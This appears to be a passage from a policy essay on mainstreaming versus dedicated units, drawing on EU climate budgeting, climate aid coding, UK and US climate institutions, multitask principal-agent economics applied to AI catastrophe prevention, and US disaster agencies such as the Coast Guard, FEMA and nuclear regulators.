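The Commission proposed spending 25% of the EU budget for 2021–2027 on climate, and governments and the European Parliament settled on at least 30%, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Climate mainstreaming* (2021). They applied the same target to NextGenerationEU, the EU's pandemic recovery fund. The law now sets separate shares for the main programmes, such as 60% for the Connecting Europe Facility and 35% for research. If a programme falls short, the Commission can make up the difference in later years or elsewhere in the budget. The One Planet Summit, an international climate initiative, calls this the climate adjustment mechanism. Recovery money must also meet a "do no significant harm" test, although governments can still support fossil fuels in exceptional cases.

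These changes give programme managers a target of their own, which the gender policies of most aid agencies never did. But the Commission corrected only some coefficients and otherwise kept its method of counting climate spending, and the European Court of Auditors expected most of the old problems to continue. The Commission's *Climate mainstreaming* projects €662 billion of climate spending for the period, or 34% of the total. That figure comes from much the same method as the 20.1%, so it is a poor guide to how much the EU will have done.

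For 2028–2034 the Commission has proposed a higher target of 35%, or about €695 billion. The European Parliament's *Impacts of the 2028-2034 MFF Proposals on Climate and Environment* describes this as a single target for climate and environment together, so the EU could meet it while spending a smaller share on climate than it does now. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *The 2028-2034 EU long-term budget* (2025) finds that the targets for individual programmes add up to €35 billion less than the overall figure. The proposal also excludes defence and security spending from the base for the calculation, so the amount for climate and environment shrinks as defence spending grows.

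The current budget has both dedicated and mainstreamed funds. *How fit for purpose is the EU's 2028-2034 MFF*, an assessment by the consultancy Trinomics, finds that the proposed budget would deliver climate and environment money mainly through two very large funds, one for national and regional plans and one for competitiveness. At least 43% of each would have to serve climate and environmental aims. LIFE, the EU's small dedicated programme for the environment and climate, would no longer be separate, a pattern Hannan also complained about in gender policy. IDDRI, a French policy institute, notes that the 0, 40 and 100% coefficients would stay, so the EU would depend more heavily on the part of its system that auditors trust least.

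### Two attempts to recode climate aid

Donor countries apply the Rio markers to their own aid projects, and they have a reason to be generous, since they have promised poorer countries large sums for climate action. Michaelowa and Michaelowa (2010), in *Coding Error or Statistical Embellishment?*, checked what the labels covered. They searched 636,962 aid activities by 21 donors from 1995 to 2008 for climate-related keywords, then read the results by hand and rechecked the cases where they disagreed with the donor. (A journal published the study in 2011.)

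Donors had marked 10,414 activities as relevant to climate. About 41% clearly were, 28% had descriptions too thin to judge, and 31% clearly had nothing to do with climate change. The unrelated activities included a Belgian film festival about love, tobacco control funded by New Zealand, and a Belgian project on the "monetary climate" of the Democratic Republic of Congo, which was probably marked because of a keyword search. Donors also left 12,238 activities with some relation to climate unmarked. Some of these omissions were correct, because the marker officially covered only emissions cuts at the time.

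Carelessness would explain errors in both directions, but Michaelowa and Michaelowa also found that false labels were more common where green parties held more seats in parliament, and less common under left-wing governments. They interpret this to mean that voters who care about the environment reward the appearance of climate aid, while governments that care about it themselves are more likely to provide actual climate aid. The effects are a percentage point or less, which still matters because donors had wrongly marked only about half a per cent of all activities. The models leave most of the variation unexplained.

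Malte Toetzke, Florian Egli and Anna Stünzi did a larger version with a language model. They trained it on 1,500 climate projects and ran it on 2.7 million descriptions of aid projects from 2000 to 2019, as Toetzke explains in Climate Change AI's *Using Machine Learning to Track International Climate Finance* (2022). The model identified about 80,000 climate projects worth $80 billion. For 2016 to 2019, after the Paris climate agreement, its total was 64% below the official one.

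Egli (2022), in *COP27*, puts the gap for the same years at only about 40%. The two numbers probably measure different things. *Climate finance*, a review by the aid-data organisation Development Initiatives, explains that the 64% compares the model's total with the full value of every project with a climate marker. When donors report to the UN, they usually count only part of the value of projects with a secondary climate aim, most often 40%, so their official claims are lower. Egli's figure is a fairer measure of how much donors exaggerated to the UN, while the 64% better reflects how loosely they use the marker.

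Projects marked as having climate as their principal aim should be the easiest to link to climate, yet the model found a link in only about 68% of them. The share was around 90% for Canada and Portugal, under 40% for France and about 19% for Japan. I would not read the Japanese figure as proof of bad faith, because the model relies on donors' project descriptions and Japan's are very short. But France and Japan together provided nearly half of bilateral climate finance from 2017 to 2020, so misjudging either country's projects would distort the total.

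Development Initiatives also shows that the share of bilateral aid with a climate marker rose from 7% to 27% between 2009 and the early 2020s, and that nearly all of the increase was in projects where climate was a secondary aim. Aid with climate as its principal aim grew only about as fast as aid in general. When the organisation applied the standards Britain used in 2022 to older British projects, the growth in British climate aid since 2016 fell from 34% to 7%. Reported mainstreaming can therefore grow quickly while the projects themselves change slowly.

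### Amsterdam and Rotterdam

Spending figures don't show how officials behave when climate becomes part of their job. Dutch cities offer a rare direct comparison of dedicated and mainstreamed approaches to adaptation, which means preparing for floods, heat and other effects of climate change. Rotterdam ran a dedicated climate initiative with public and private partners. It had €30 million, including €20 million for physical pilot projects such as a floating exhibition pavilion and a "water plaza", a square that holds rainwater in a downpour and serves as a playground in dry weather. Amsterdam instead made adaptation part of its departments' existing work.

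Researchers who compared the two cities reasoned that a dedicated approach should move faster, because politicians have committed themselves to the goal and given it money and staff. A mainstreamed goal relies on existing commitments to things like housing or drainage. It can survive without much political attention, but it needs determined individuals to find opportunities, so progress is likely to be erratic. Two cities can illustrate this reasoning but are too few to prove it. Rotterdam's pilots show that reserved money gets things built, but not whether ordinary building projects changed too.

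In the summer of 2012, researchers also asked 27 officials from departments in Amsterdam, Rotterdam and The Hague to rank 48 statements according to their department's view. One group of departments denied that adaptation was mainly their responsibility and said they had no budget for it and more important tasks to do. The same group agreed most strongly that mainstreaming was better than creating a separate department. Four of the six departments in the group were in Amsterdam, including the city's own climate and sustainability office, and only one was in Rotterdam.

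Support for mainstreaming can evidently be a polite way to decline the work. The sample is small, usually with one person speaking for each department, and it did not include any department for water, planning or public health. Those departments already had related duties, some of them legal, so they could handle a new concern as part of their existing work. An official in The Hague argued the opposite, that if one department gets the responsibility, the others may assume it has taken care of the problem.

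The wider record on adaptation resembles the Amsterdam case. According to Utrecht University's *Worldwide policy not yet ready for climate change*, a literature review led by Hens Runhaar found that governments had mainstreamed adaptation on paper but that this seldom led to concrete action. Political backing, private partners and individual champions helped, while lack of money, information, guidance and cooperation hindered it. Runhaar still regards mainstreaming as the most efficient route to lasting change, because a greener street can both reduce flooding and make a neighbourhood more pleasant, but the review offers little evidence so far that mainstreaming has brought such change.

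### A British department that came and went

Britain twice reorganised the departments responsible for climate policy while keeping the same law. In 2008 Gordon Brown's government created the Department of Energy and Climate Change, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act. The Act set a legally binding target for 2050, required a limit on emissions for every five-year period, and set up the Climate Change Committee to advise on those limits and report on progress each year. Ministers can reject the Committee's advice on a limit, but they must explain why.

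In July 2016 Theresa May abolished the department and moved its work into a new ministry for business, energy and industrial strategy. Many environmentalists expected climate to lose out to business, but in 2019, with no dedicated department, Parliament followed the Committee's advice and tightened the 2050 target from an 80% cut to net zero. Rishi Sunak in effect restored the old department in February 2023 by creating the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. Seven months later he postponed the ban on new petrol and diesel cars from 2030 to 2035.

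So whether the department existed is a poor predictor of what governments did. The legal targets and the Committee lasted throughout, and outsiders could enforce the targets in court. In 2022 and 2024, campaigners persuaded the High Court that the government's plans for meeting its carbon budgets did not comply with the Act.

The dedicated department mattered while it existed. Its Energy Act of 2013 created the long-term contracts that paid for much of Britain's offshore wind, and the departments that succeeded it kept using them. But one of the most effective measures against coal was a carbon tax on power stations that the Treasury introduced the same year. Cutting coal from about 40% of Britain's electricity in 2012 to about 2% in 2020 took both a specialist ministry and a powerful generalist one.

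The same Act is less demanding on adaptation. It requires governments to assess the risks and publish a programme every five years, but it sets no binding target, and the environment ministry leads the work alongside many other duties. In 2023 the Committee called the previous ten years a lost decade for adaptation. Emissions are easier to measure than readiness for a flood, which explains some of the difference in results. Still, the same committee got far more out of ministers on emissions, where the law set a numerical target.

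The UK's Climate Change Committee cannot make policy. The Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised in October 2025 to repeal the Climate Change Act, though her party would have to win an election first.

### The American orders

President Biden's Executive Order 14008, signed a week after he took office in January 2021, was one of the broadest attempts to make climate a responsibility of the whole federal government. It brought the heads of 21 federal departments and agencies into a National Climate Task Force and told agencies to write plans for adapting their buildings and operations. It also created a climate policy office in the White House. On paper this was a twin-track approach, and it had the president's personal support.

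President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. This ended the agencies' duty to plan for climate change, and he didn't need Congress to do it. He had done the same in March 2017, when he revoked Barack Obama's 2013 order that agencies prepare for climate change.

Climate measures that Congress had passed were harder to remove. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 put tax credits for clean energy into law, and companies planned factories and power plants around them. Republicans sharply cut the credits for wind and solar power in July 2025, but they had to pass a new law to do so, and they kept the credits for nuclear and geothermal power into the 2030s.

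## Why does a priority fade when it is added to everyone's work?

Unlike the American climate orders, most of the shared duties in the gender and climate records faded without anyone repealing them, and many of the officials who let them fade agreed with the goal. Economists have a fairly simple explanation that doesn't assume hostility or laziness. People have limited time, and their superiors can see the results of some tasks much better than others.

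### One person, several tasks

The basic model comes from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991). Earlier models of a principal, who wants work done, and an agent, who does it, mostly gave the agent a single task. The paper starts from a debate about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to focus on the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. A single-task model can't capture the opponents' worry because it includes no other work for the teacher to neglect.

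In their model, the agent spends t₁ hours on one task and t₂ on another. The burden of the work on the agent, C(t₁ + t₂), depends only on the total hours, so an extra hour on one task makes the next hour on the other more tiring. The principal can't see the hours, only a measure of each task's results that includes some random error. The principal pays a fixed salary, plus a₁ for each unit of the first measure and a₂ for each unit of the second.

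The agent keeps adding hours to a task until the cost of one more hour, C′, equals the pay for it. If the agent works on both tasks, then a₁ = C′(t₁ + t₂) and a₂ = C′(t₁ + t₂), so the pay rates a₁ and a₂ must be equal. If they differ, the agent puts every paid hour into the better-paid task.

If nobody can measure the second task, the principal has no result to pay for, so a₂ is zero, and the agent will divide the hours only if a₁ is zero too. A principal who needs both tasks may therefore do best to pay a flat salary, even with a perfect measure of the first task. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a builder who remodels a house. If the job is worthless to the owner without care and attention to detail, which nobody can measure, a bonus for finishing on time does harm. The proof assumes that people willingly do some work without extra pay and will divide it as the principal asks.

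Most measures are neither perfect nor useless. Rewarding an imprecise one makes pay partly a matter of luck, and a cautious agent wants compensation for that. For a task that doesn't compete with others, the best reward rate is a = B′ / (1 + rC″σ²), where B′ is the value of another hour to the principal, r is the agent's dislike of risk, C″ is how fast the cost of another hour rises, and σ² is the variance of the measurement error. If B′ and rC″ both equal 1, the best rate is 1 for a perfect measure, 0.5 when the variance is 1 and 0.1 when it is 9.

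Tasks don't always compete. Holmstrom and Milgrom find a stronger case for rewarding a measured task when work on it also makes an unmeasured one easier. For example, a cyber-defence agency that gets credit for stopping ordinary intruders probably also gets better at stopping intruders who use AI.

### Forty hours a week

Suppose an official in an economics ministry works 40 hours a week. Each hour spent on a growth programme brings a reward b, which in government is mostly the minister's approval and a better chance of promotion. Each hour spent on preventing an AI catastrophe brings only v, the official's private sense that the work matters.

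If v and b stay constant through the week, the official spends all 40 hours on whichever is higher. With v at 10, a rise in b from 9 to 11 moves the whole week from prevention to growth. In practice, each further hour of prevention probably matters less to the official, since people deal with their biggest worry first. So suppose the first hour of prevention is worth v to the official and the value falls steadily to zero by the fortieth. The official works on prevention until the next hour of it is worth less than b, which comes to 40 × (1 − b/v) hours, or none if b is at least as high as v.

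| Reward for an hour of growth work (b) | Prevention hours if v = 10 | Prevention hours if v = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 32 |
| 8 | 8 | 24 |
| 10 | 0 | 20 |
| 12 | 0 | 16 |

The official in the middle column values prevention as much as before, but time spent on it falls from three days a week to nothing because growth work has become more rewarding, for instance when an election is near. Training and awareness campaigns, which the aid agencies relied on for gender equality, aim to raise v. They can work, but v has to keep pace with b. To get ten hours of prevention from this official, a minister would have to hold b at 7.5, and ministers have limited control over b because much of it comes from voters, the press and the Treasury.

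### Two posts

Holmstrom and Milgrom also worked out how an employer should divide many small tasks between two equally able people. No task should have two people answerable for it, because both would then be exposed to luck in the same unreliable measure of their performance. Unlike the usual complaint that each person leaves shared work to the other, this objection applies even if both work hard. The employer should also give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to the other. The first person can then have strong rewards without neglecting anything, while the second gets weaker rewards and should have a somewhat lighter load.

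In the example, two officials with v at 10 and b at 8 each spend 8 hours a week on prevention, so prevention gets 16 hours in total and growth gets 64. If the ministry instead assigns one official to each task, each task gets 40 hours. If b then rises to 12, two officials who shared both tasks would drop prevention altogether, but the prevention specialist would still spend 40 hours on it.

That is true only if the specialist can't drift back to growth work. Holmstrom and Milgrom treat restrictions on other activities as a substitute for rewards, and predict that employers will rely on restrictions most where performance is hardest to measure. An employer may even be right to ban the more valuable of two side activities if it would take up too much of the employee's time. So a ministry could bar its prevention staff from helping with an investment summit even if it thinks the summit is important.

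The 40 hours are also optimistic. The specialist's pay doesn't depend on results, so the ministry relies on the specialist's willingness to work without that incentive, and it matters a lot whom it hires.

### Careers and missions

Civil servants on flat salaries may at first seem like a counterexample. If nobody gets a bonus for growth, b should be close to zero, and officials should divide their hours as the minister asks. In *The Internal Organization of Government*, Tirole (1993) agreed that formal rewards in government are weak and argued that they should be, because agencies have several goals, many of them hard to measure, and often no rival to compare themselves with. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, has to curb pollution at a reasonable cost to industry, and it is hard to say what cost is reasonable.

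Tirole thought that career concerns were at least as pervasive in government as in business. Officials want promotion, re-election or a good job outside, and they organise their work around a mission that helps them get it. That mission may not be the one that serves the public best, and it may not be in officials' interest to balance several missions.

Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999) modelled this in *The economics of career concerns, part II*. They found that specialisation strengthens officials' incentives and that having several missions weakens them, especially when the missions are "fuzzy", meaning that outsiders aren't sure which ones the agency is really pursuing. Officials' careers depend on what other people can infer from their results. If an official divides a year between growth, fairness and catastrophic risk, and the fairness work goes badly, a future employer can't tell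 whether the official lacked ability or just spent the time elsewhere. A dedicated unit may therefore help by giving its staff a chance to earn a reputation for their work, apart from any benefit of protecting their time.

### A defender for each cause

The multitask model covers effort but not how a minister learns what to do. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) models agents who collect evidence for and against a policy. The decision maker can't verify how hard they searched, so their reward has to depend on the final decision.

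Suppose a minister asks one analyst to look for arguments both for and against a new rule on frontier AI. Each search takes a month and has a 40% chance of finding something solid. If both searches succeed, the findings cancel out and the minister does nothing, just as if the analyst had found nothing. So the minister rewards the analyst only when the evidence favors one side. An analyst who searches one side has a 40% chance of the reward. Searching the other side as well raises the chance to only 48%, because evidence on both sides earns nothing, so few people would do the second month of work.

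With two analysts, one for each side, the minister can reward each analyst when the decision goes their way. Each has a 24% chance of winning after a month's search and no chance without it. The minister can now get both searches done with a reward a third as large.

This argument for biased departments doesn't depend on protecting anyone's time. A single balanced AI office has a weak incentive to find the strongest case for either growth or safety. Evaluators recorded that colleagues dismissed gender specialists as lobbyists, but on this argument lobbying is their job, as long as somebody else lobbies for the other side and the person who decides hears both.

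*Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) examines whether the two sides should search at the same time or in turn. In most European countries, spending ministries first argue for bigger budgets, and the finance ministry then looks for reasons to cut them. If both sides search at once and one finds something early, the other has little reason to continue unless the decision maker also rewards keeping the status quo, and that reward can go to a side that did no research. If one side goes second, the decision maker can set its reward in light of what the first side found. Searching in turn saves money but makes the process slower or leaves less research done. A prevention unit that reviews a growth ministry's proposals is in the finance ministry's position, and it needs credit for the proposals that do not go ahead.

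Beniers and colleagues assume that neither side can forge or hide evidence. Real departments can at least choose which figures to mention, and a minister with no expertise may not notice what they leave out.

### Agencies and the goals they can count

Biber (2009) applied the multitask model to American federal agencies in *Too Many Things to Do*. Congress gives most agencies several goals, then adds duties that apply to all of them, on environmental impact, paperwork, freedom of information, small businesses and racial discrimination. Biber concluded that agencies will regularly underperform on goals that are hard to measure and that conflict with easily measured ones. This can happen even if no industry has captured the agency and its staff want what Congress wants, because Congress still has to reward what it can see.

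One example comes from the political scientist James Q. Wilson. The Federal Bureau of Investigation long concentrated on bank robberies and kidnappings at the expense of drug distribution and organised crime, because agents found them easier to investigate and prosecute and the work carried less risk of scandal and corruption.

An agency could in theory protect its neglected goals by measuring them better, but several things get in the way. Some goals are hard to measure, and others cost too much to measure. A researcher in the 1980s estimated that tracking one major bird species in one national forest could cost more than $1 million a year. Agencies that pay less than private employers also use a clear mission to attract staff, who then defend that mission. And an agency that starts with one goal tends to keep hiring from the profession that serves it.

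The US Forest Service had all these problems. Its founding law of 1897 concerned timber and water. In the 1950s over 90% of its professional staff were foresters, and managers promoted from within. Congress added recreation, grazing and wildlife to its responsibilities in 1960, then soil, scenery and species diversity in 1976. Yet logging in the national forests reached historic highs in the 1980s. Some of the Service's planning software required a minimum output of timber whatever the effect on other resources.

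The Service was also slow to collect information on the goals it neglected. Biologists began to warn in the 1970s that logging threatened the spotted owl, which lives in old forests, but the Service took years to compile data on it. In 1991 congressional auditors found that the Service and another land agency spent very little on wildlife and regularly skipped the monitoring they had promised in their own plans. A second congressional office reported similar gaps in 1992. So an agency partly chooses the σ² in the formula. An office that neglects a goal has no reason to measure it, and without measurements outsiders can't easily prove the neglect.

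### Rare catastrophes

Preventing rare catastrophes comes close to the completely unmeasurable task that Holmstrom and Milgrom used as a limiting case. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, and a good official halves that chance. The chance of ten years without a disaster is then about 95% under the good official and 90% under one who does nothing. Nobody could fairly base a promotion on that difference. Even a hundred quiet years would be only about 1.7 times as likely under the good official. A disaster wouldn't settle the matter either, since the good official would still have a 5% chance of one in any ten years.

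Decision-makers also get feedback too late. A minister who abolishes the good official's job saves money immediately. The chance of a disaster rises by about 1.5 percentage points over the next three years, so the minister will almost certainly leave office before any harm is visible. Growth programmes, by contrast, produce announcements, jobs and statistics within those three years.

Managers can respond by counting activities, such as exercises held, reports published or staff trained. These activities are real work, but rewarding them shifts effort towards whatever is counted. In 1989 a South Carolina teacher gave pupils answers to the state tests to improve her own rating. A prevention office faces milder temptations of the same kind, such as setting exercises that are easy to pass. Some parts of the work allow quick and honest checks, such as whether a developer has secured its model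 against theft, but the outcome that everyone cares about does not.

### When the split stops paying

So far the specialist has worked alone, but a prevention specialist usually depends on the person in the growth post, who knows what companies plan to build and makes decisions on contracts, licences and subsidies. Without that knowledge and those decisions, the specialist writes advice that nobody uses.

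In the example, let s be the share of the specialist's work that takes effect. Assume that the growth official leaves prevention entirely to the specialist, as embassy staff at Sweden's aid agency left gender to their focal points. Suppose the government values an hour of growth work at 1 and an effective hour of prevention at 3. The two separate posts are then worth 40 + (3 × 40 × s), or 40 + 120s. The two generalists have all the information they need, so every hour they spend on prevention takes effect. With v at 10 and b at 8, they spend 64 hours on growth and 16 on prevention, which are worth 64 + (3 × 16), or 112. The separate posts are worth more only if s is above 60%.

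| Situation | Prevention hours from two generalists | Value of their work | Share s needed for the split to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate conviction (v = 10, b = 8) | 16 | 112 | above 60% |
| Stronger pull of growth (v = 10, b = 10) | 0 | 80 | above 33% |
| Strong conviction (v = 20, b = 8) | 48 | 176 | the split never pays |

An isolated specialist is better than generalists who do nothing, even if two thirds of the advice is wasted, but worse than generalists who care. The calculation overstates what the generalists would achieve, since they are unlikely to know as much about AI as a specialist. If only half of their prevention work were any good, their total in the first row would be 88, and the split would be better once s was above 40%.

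The split can still work if the two officials cooperate. If the growth official spent five hours a week answering the specialist's questions, and this raised s from 40% to 90%, the two posts would be worth 143 instead of 88. But the growth official is not rewarded for those five hours, so the multitask problem returns on a smaller scale. It is probably easier to solve there, because a manager can check whether documents arrived and questions were answered much more easily than whether a catastrophe has become less likely.

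Some tasks can't be split. The US Food and Drug Administration has to make new drugs available quickly and keep dangerous ones off the market, and it does both through the same decision about each drug. Holmstrom and Milgrom conceded that their model exaggerates an employer's freedom to separate tasks, since a worker who produces things also determines their quality. A ministry that buys an AI system has the same difficulty, because the safety of the purchase depends on how the buyers write the contract. *Authority and Specialization under Informational Interdependence* (Habermacher 2022) models the general problem with a firm that has two products, where each piece of information matters to the design of both.

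Biber also considers leaving the goals with one agency and giving a second agency some power over the first. If the second agency can only comment, its influence depends on persuasion and political pressure. If it can block decisions, as the wildlife agency can under the Endangered Species Act, it protects the neglected goal better but causes delay and lawsuits. He expects that Congress will have to trade off these remedies against one another, much as it trades off the goals.

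### Tests in government

Most of the evidence that Holmstrom and Milgrom cite comes from companies. In the electronics industry, the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own sales staff was how hard the firm found it to measure each person's sales. Managers of chain-owned fast-food restaurants typically get no bonus based on sales or profit, while franchisees in nearly identical restaurants keep at least 90% of sales. Both patterns fit the model, but neither involves a public goal that lacks a measure.

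Biber's Forest Service case is the most detailed evidence from government, but he calls the outcome probably "overdetermined" because the White House and powerful members of Congress were also pressing for more timber. The agency may therefore have favored timber because its political superiors wanted it to, an explanation the multitask model excludes by assuming that the principal really wants both tasks done. If a government says it cares about prevention but mainly wants growth, officials who neglect prevention are doing what it wants, and a better division of posts won't change much.

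Surveys of Forest Service staff give some support to both explanations. In the early 1980s employees generally favoured timber over environmental protection, which suggests that the agency's culture was responsible. By the early 1990s staff said that wildlife and recreation ought to come first but that timber still did, which is closer to the example of the official whose rewards outweigh their convictions.

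The gender evaluations also fit the model, but they include no successful agency, so they can't be used to test it. Economists, including Burgess, Propper and colleagues (2017) in *Incentives in the Public Sector*, have studied how officials respond to incentives within one agency, but that is a narrower question than whether a government should separate two goals. The closest thing to a test of the broader question is what happened when governments merged or split the agencies responsible for other disasters.

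## How have other disaster risks fared with and without their own unit?

American governments have often merged or split the agencies that deal with disasters, usually soon after something went wrong. The results are hard to interpret because a disaster also changes budgets, leaders and public opinion. The largest merger of recent decades created the Department of Homeland Security in 2003, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It put 22 agencies, with nearly a quarter of a million employees, under a secretary who would be judged on terrorism. Two of them, the Coast Guard and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), had large duties that had little to do with terrorism.

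### The Coast Guard's older missions

The Coast Guard rescues sailors, enforces fishing rules, inspects ships and deals with oil spills. In *Crisis Bureaucracy*, Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast (2006) argued that merging it into the Department of Homeland Security threatened this work, and that the threat was part of the merger's appeal to the White House. President George W. Bush first opposed creating a new department, then proposed one far larger than anyone else's and promised that it would need no extra money. Agencies with new security duties and no new money would have to take resources from their old duties. Cohen and her colleagues conceded that they couldn't establish how far Bush and his advisers had planned this, but they thought the promise made little sense otherwise.

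The Coast Guard did less safety and environmental work after the September 11 attacks and its move into the Department of Homeland Security, according to Cuéllar's *Running Aground* (2007). The hours its boats, cutters and planes spent protecting fish and other marine life fell by a third, while hours on marine safety fell by 43% and hours on environmental protection by 64%. Annual spending on environmental protection dropped from over $250 million in 2001 to under $150 million in 2005. The Coast Guard also issued about two safety and environmental rules a year inside the new department, compared with almost four in the later Clinton years.

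But the hours fell before the Coast Guard had finished moving into the department, as Cuéllar acknowledged. Stubbs (2002), writing before Congress passed the law that created the department, recorded in *Where to Place the U.S. Coast Guard For Success* that port security rose from less than 2% of the Coast Guard's activity to 56% after the attacks. The attacks therefore caused the first drop, and the merger can at most have prolonged it. The Coast Guard had also begun to issue fewer rules in Bush's first two years.

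The effect of the lost hours is also disputed. *Coast Guard Programs* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, compared 2003 with the period before the attacks. Hours on search and rescue had fallen by 22%, yet the Coast Guard still saved over 87% of mariners in distress, above its target of 85%. Hours on fisheries had fallen by 26%, but about 97% of fishermen still complied with the rules. Coast Guard officials credited better intelligence and technology but had little data to support this.

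The compliance figure covers only boats that the Coast Guard boarded, so Cuéllar was right to distrust it. If inspectors board fewer boats, they can miss a rise in illegal fishing. But the 64% drop has a similar weakness, because the auditors said environmental and safety staff do most of their work without boats or aircraft. Cuéllar found this explanation hard to accept because both jobs depend on inspections.

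GAO's chart of hours by programme shows that the official division between old and new missions only roughly predicts which programmes lost hours. Drug interdiction lost 44% of its hours, more than rescue or fisheries, although the government classed it as a homeland security mission. Icebreaking, an older civilian duty, gained 44%. The Coast Guard seems to have moved ships to whatever was most urgent.

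Congress had expected trouble, and the House committee that handled the bill voted to keep the Coast Guard out of the department. When that failed, legislators added section 888 to the Homeland Security Act, which forbids the secretary to reduce any Coast Guard mission substantially and requires the department's inspector general to check every year. The section ring-fences a level of effort within a merged department without creating a separate agency.

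By 2005 the Coast Guard's hours on its older missions had returned to within 3% of their previous level, according to an inspector general's report that the Congressional Research Service (2006) quotes. By 2011 they were about 10% above that level, and hours on security missions were up 91%, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Annual Review of the United States Coast Guard's Mission Performance (FY 2011)* (2012). The inspectors did not verify the Coast Guard's data.

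Section 888 probably helped, because it gave Congress a yearly figure it could object to. But the Coast Guard's budget also grew by 32% in real terms from 2001 to 2003, and the extra money could have let it restore old work even without a legal duty to do so. These figures show what happened after a shock, a merger, a safeguard and a budget increase, and nobody can separate the effects of the four.

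The figures also show an advantage of combining duties. In 2010, the year of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the Coast Guard logged about 29,000 hours on marine environmental protection, up from about 2,900 the year before. It could move ships from its other duties, which a small separate spill agency could not have done.

### FEMA before Hurricane Katrina

FEMA was an independent agency until 2003, when it was merged into the Department of Homeland Security. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Emergency Management and Homeland Security Organization*, the homeland security secretary announced in July 2005 that he would move preparedness work out of FEMA into a new part of the department. Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf coast a month later and killed more than a thousand people, and critics blamed FEMA's slow response partly on the merger.

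GAO's *Budget Issues* describes near-constant reorganisation at FEMA from 2001 to 2005. Congress usually pays for disaster relief through special appropriations, but the money for FEMA's everyday staff and planning had to compete with the Department of Homeland Security's other priorities. The Senate report *Hurricane Katrina* records that Michael Brown, FEMA's director during the storm, said he had repeatedly warned White House officials that the agency lacked money and people. Brown had lost his job over Katrina and had reason to blame his superiors, but GAO's account of FEMA's budget is consistent with his.

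Other storms suggest that the merger was not the main cause. FEMA was independent when Hurricane Andrew hit Florida in 1992, and its response was so poor that members of Congress talked of abolishing it. It was still inside the department when Hurricane Sandy hit the north-east in 2012, and most observers thought it did well. The better performances came under directors who had run emergency agencies before. James Lee Witt, who rebuilt FEMA after Andrew, had led Arkansas's emergency office, and Craig Fugate, the director during Sandy, had led Florida's, while Brown had no comparable experience.

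Katrina also allows a comparison within Homeland Security. The Coast Guard, which had joined the department at the same time as FEMA, rescued nearly half of the 75,000 people stranded in New Orleans, according to a press report that Cuéllar cites. It had its own ships, helicopters and crews, and local commanders could send them out without waiting for Washington. FEMA mostly coordinated other organisations and bought supplies, which is much harder when its relations with the states are changing.

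After Hurricane Katrina, eight of 11 bills before Congress would have made FEMA independent again, according to the Congressional Research Service. Senator Susan Collins, who chaired the committee that investigated the response, and Senator Joe Lieberman wanted to reunite preparedness with response but keep both in the Department of Homeland Security, close to the Coast Guard. Congress largely followed their plan in October 2006, returning most preparedness work to FEMA and barring the secretary of homeland security from substantially reducing the agency's functions. Section 888 of the Homeland Security Act protects the Coast Guard in much the same way.

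### Separating regulators from promoters

Congress has also split agencies that both promoted and regulated an industry. The Atomic Energy Commission had developed nuclear power since the 1950s while licensing reactors and setting their safety rules. By the early 1970s critics, some of them on its own staff, thought the agency was putting promotion ahead of safety. Congress abolished the Commission in 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which opened in January 1975, took over safety, and another agency, later part of the Department of Energy, took over research and development.

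Four years later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The new regulator had licensed it to operate in 1978. President Jimmy Carter's commission of inquiry found that the old promotional outlook still influenced the regulator, which was preoccupied with licensing plants. Most of its staff had come from the old agency and kept its habits. American reactors ran more safely in later decades, but after the accident regulators had also rewritten the rules and the industry had set up its own inspection body, so the split alone doesn't explain the improvement.

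The separate regulator later faced the opposite complaint. Supporters of nuclear power said that an agency responsible only for safety had no reason to care whether anyone built a reactor. In 2024, fifty years after removing promotion from the agency's role, Congress partly reversed itself and told it to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy.

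The Minerals Management Service, part of the Interior Department, had a similar mixture of duties offshore. It leased the seabed to oil companies, regulated their drilling and collected their payments, which came to billions of dollars a year. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers, and its well released about 4.9 million barrels of oil. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) recounts that within a month Interior Secretary Ken Salazar decided to split the agency, saying that its missions conflicted. By October 2011 three separate bodies handled leasing, safety and revenue.

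Carrigan (2017), in *Structured to Fail?*, disputes that competing missions explain failures like this one, arguing that they are only one influence on an agency's priorities, alongside the wishes of politicians and the public. The book examines the offshore agency, the US Federal Reserve before the financial crisis and Japan's nuclear regulator before the 2011 Fukushima meltdown. Commentators blamed all three failures on the regulators' conflicting duties, and, as Carrigan noted in an earlier doctoral thesis, policymakers overhauled the regulators each time.

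The offshore agency fits this argument fairly well. Its revenue staff worked mainly in Colorado and its drilling regulators in offices near the Gulf, so different people handled revenue and approved wells. *Why Agencies Fail*, a Middlebury College blog post, argued that when the agency hurried permits through, it was doing what members of Congress from the Gulf states expected. If so, a separate safety bureau would face the same members of Congress.

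The opposing case is also substantial. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that favours stronger regulation, called the disaster entirely preventable in *Regulatory Blowout* (2010) and blamed regulatory failures for making it possible. Carrigan's point about geography applies to revenue but not to leasing, which sat in the same offshore programme as drilling safety. An official who had to get leases into production also had to decide whether a well was safe. Both explanations can be true, since political pressure for more oil most strongly affects an office that is also responsible for producing it.

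Cases chosen because they ended in disaster can't show whether a separate unit works better. A fair test would also include single-purpose regulators, some of which have failed too. The federal government took mine safety away from the Bureau of Mines in 1973, largely because the bureau also helped the mining industry, and the work later moved to the Labor Department. Fifteen days before the Deepwater Horizon explosion, a blast killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia, which was regulated by an agency whose only job was mine safety.

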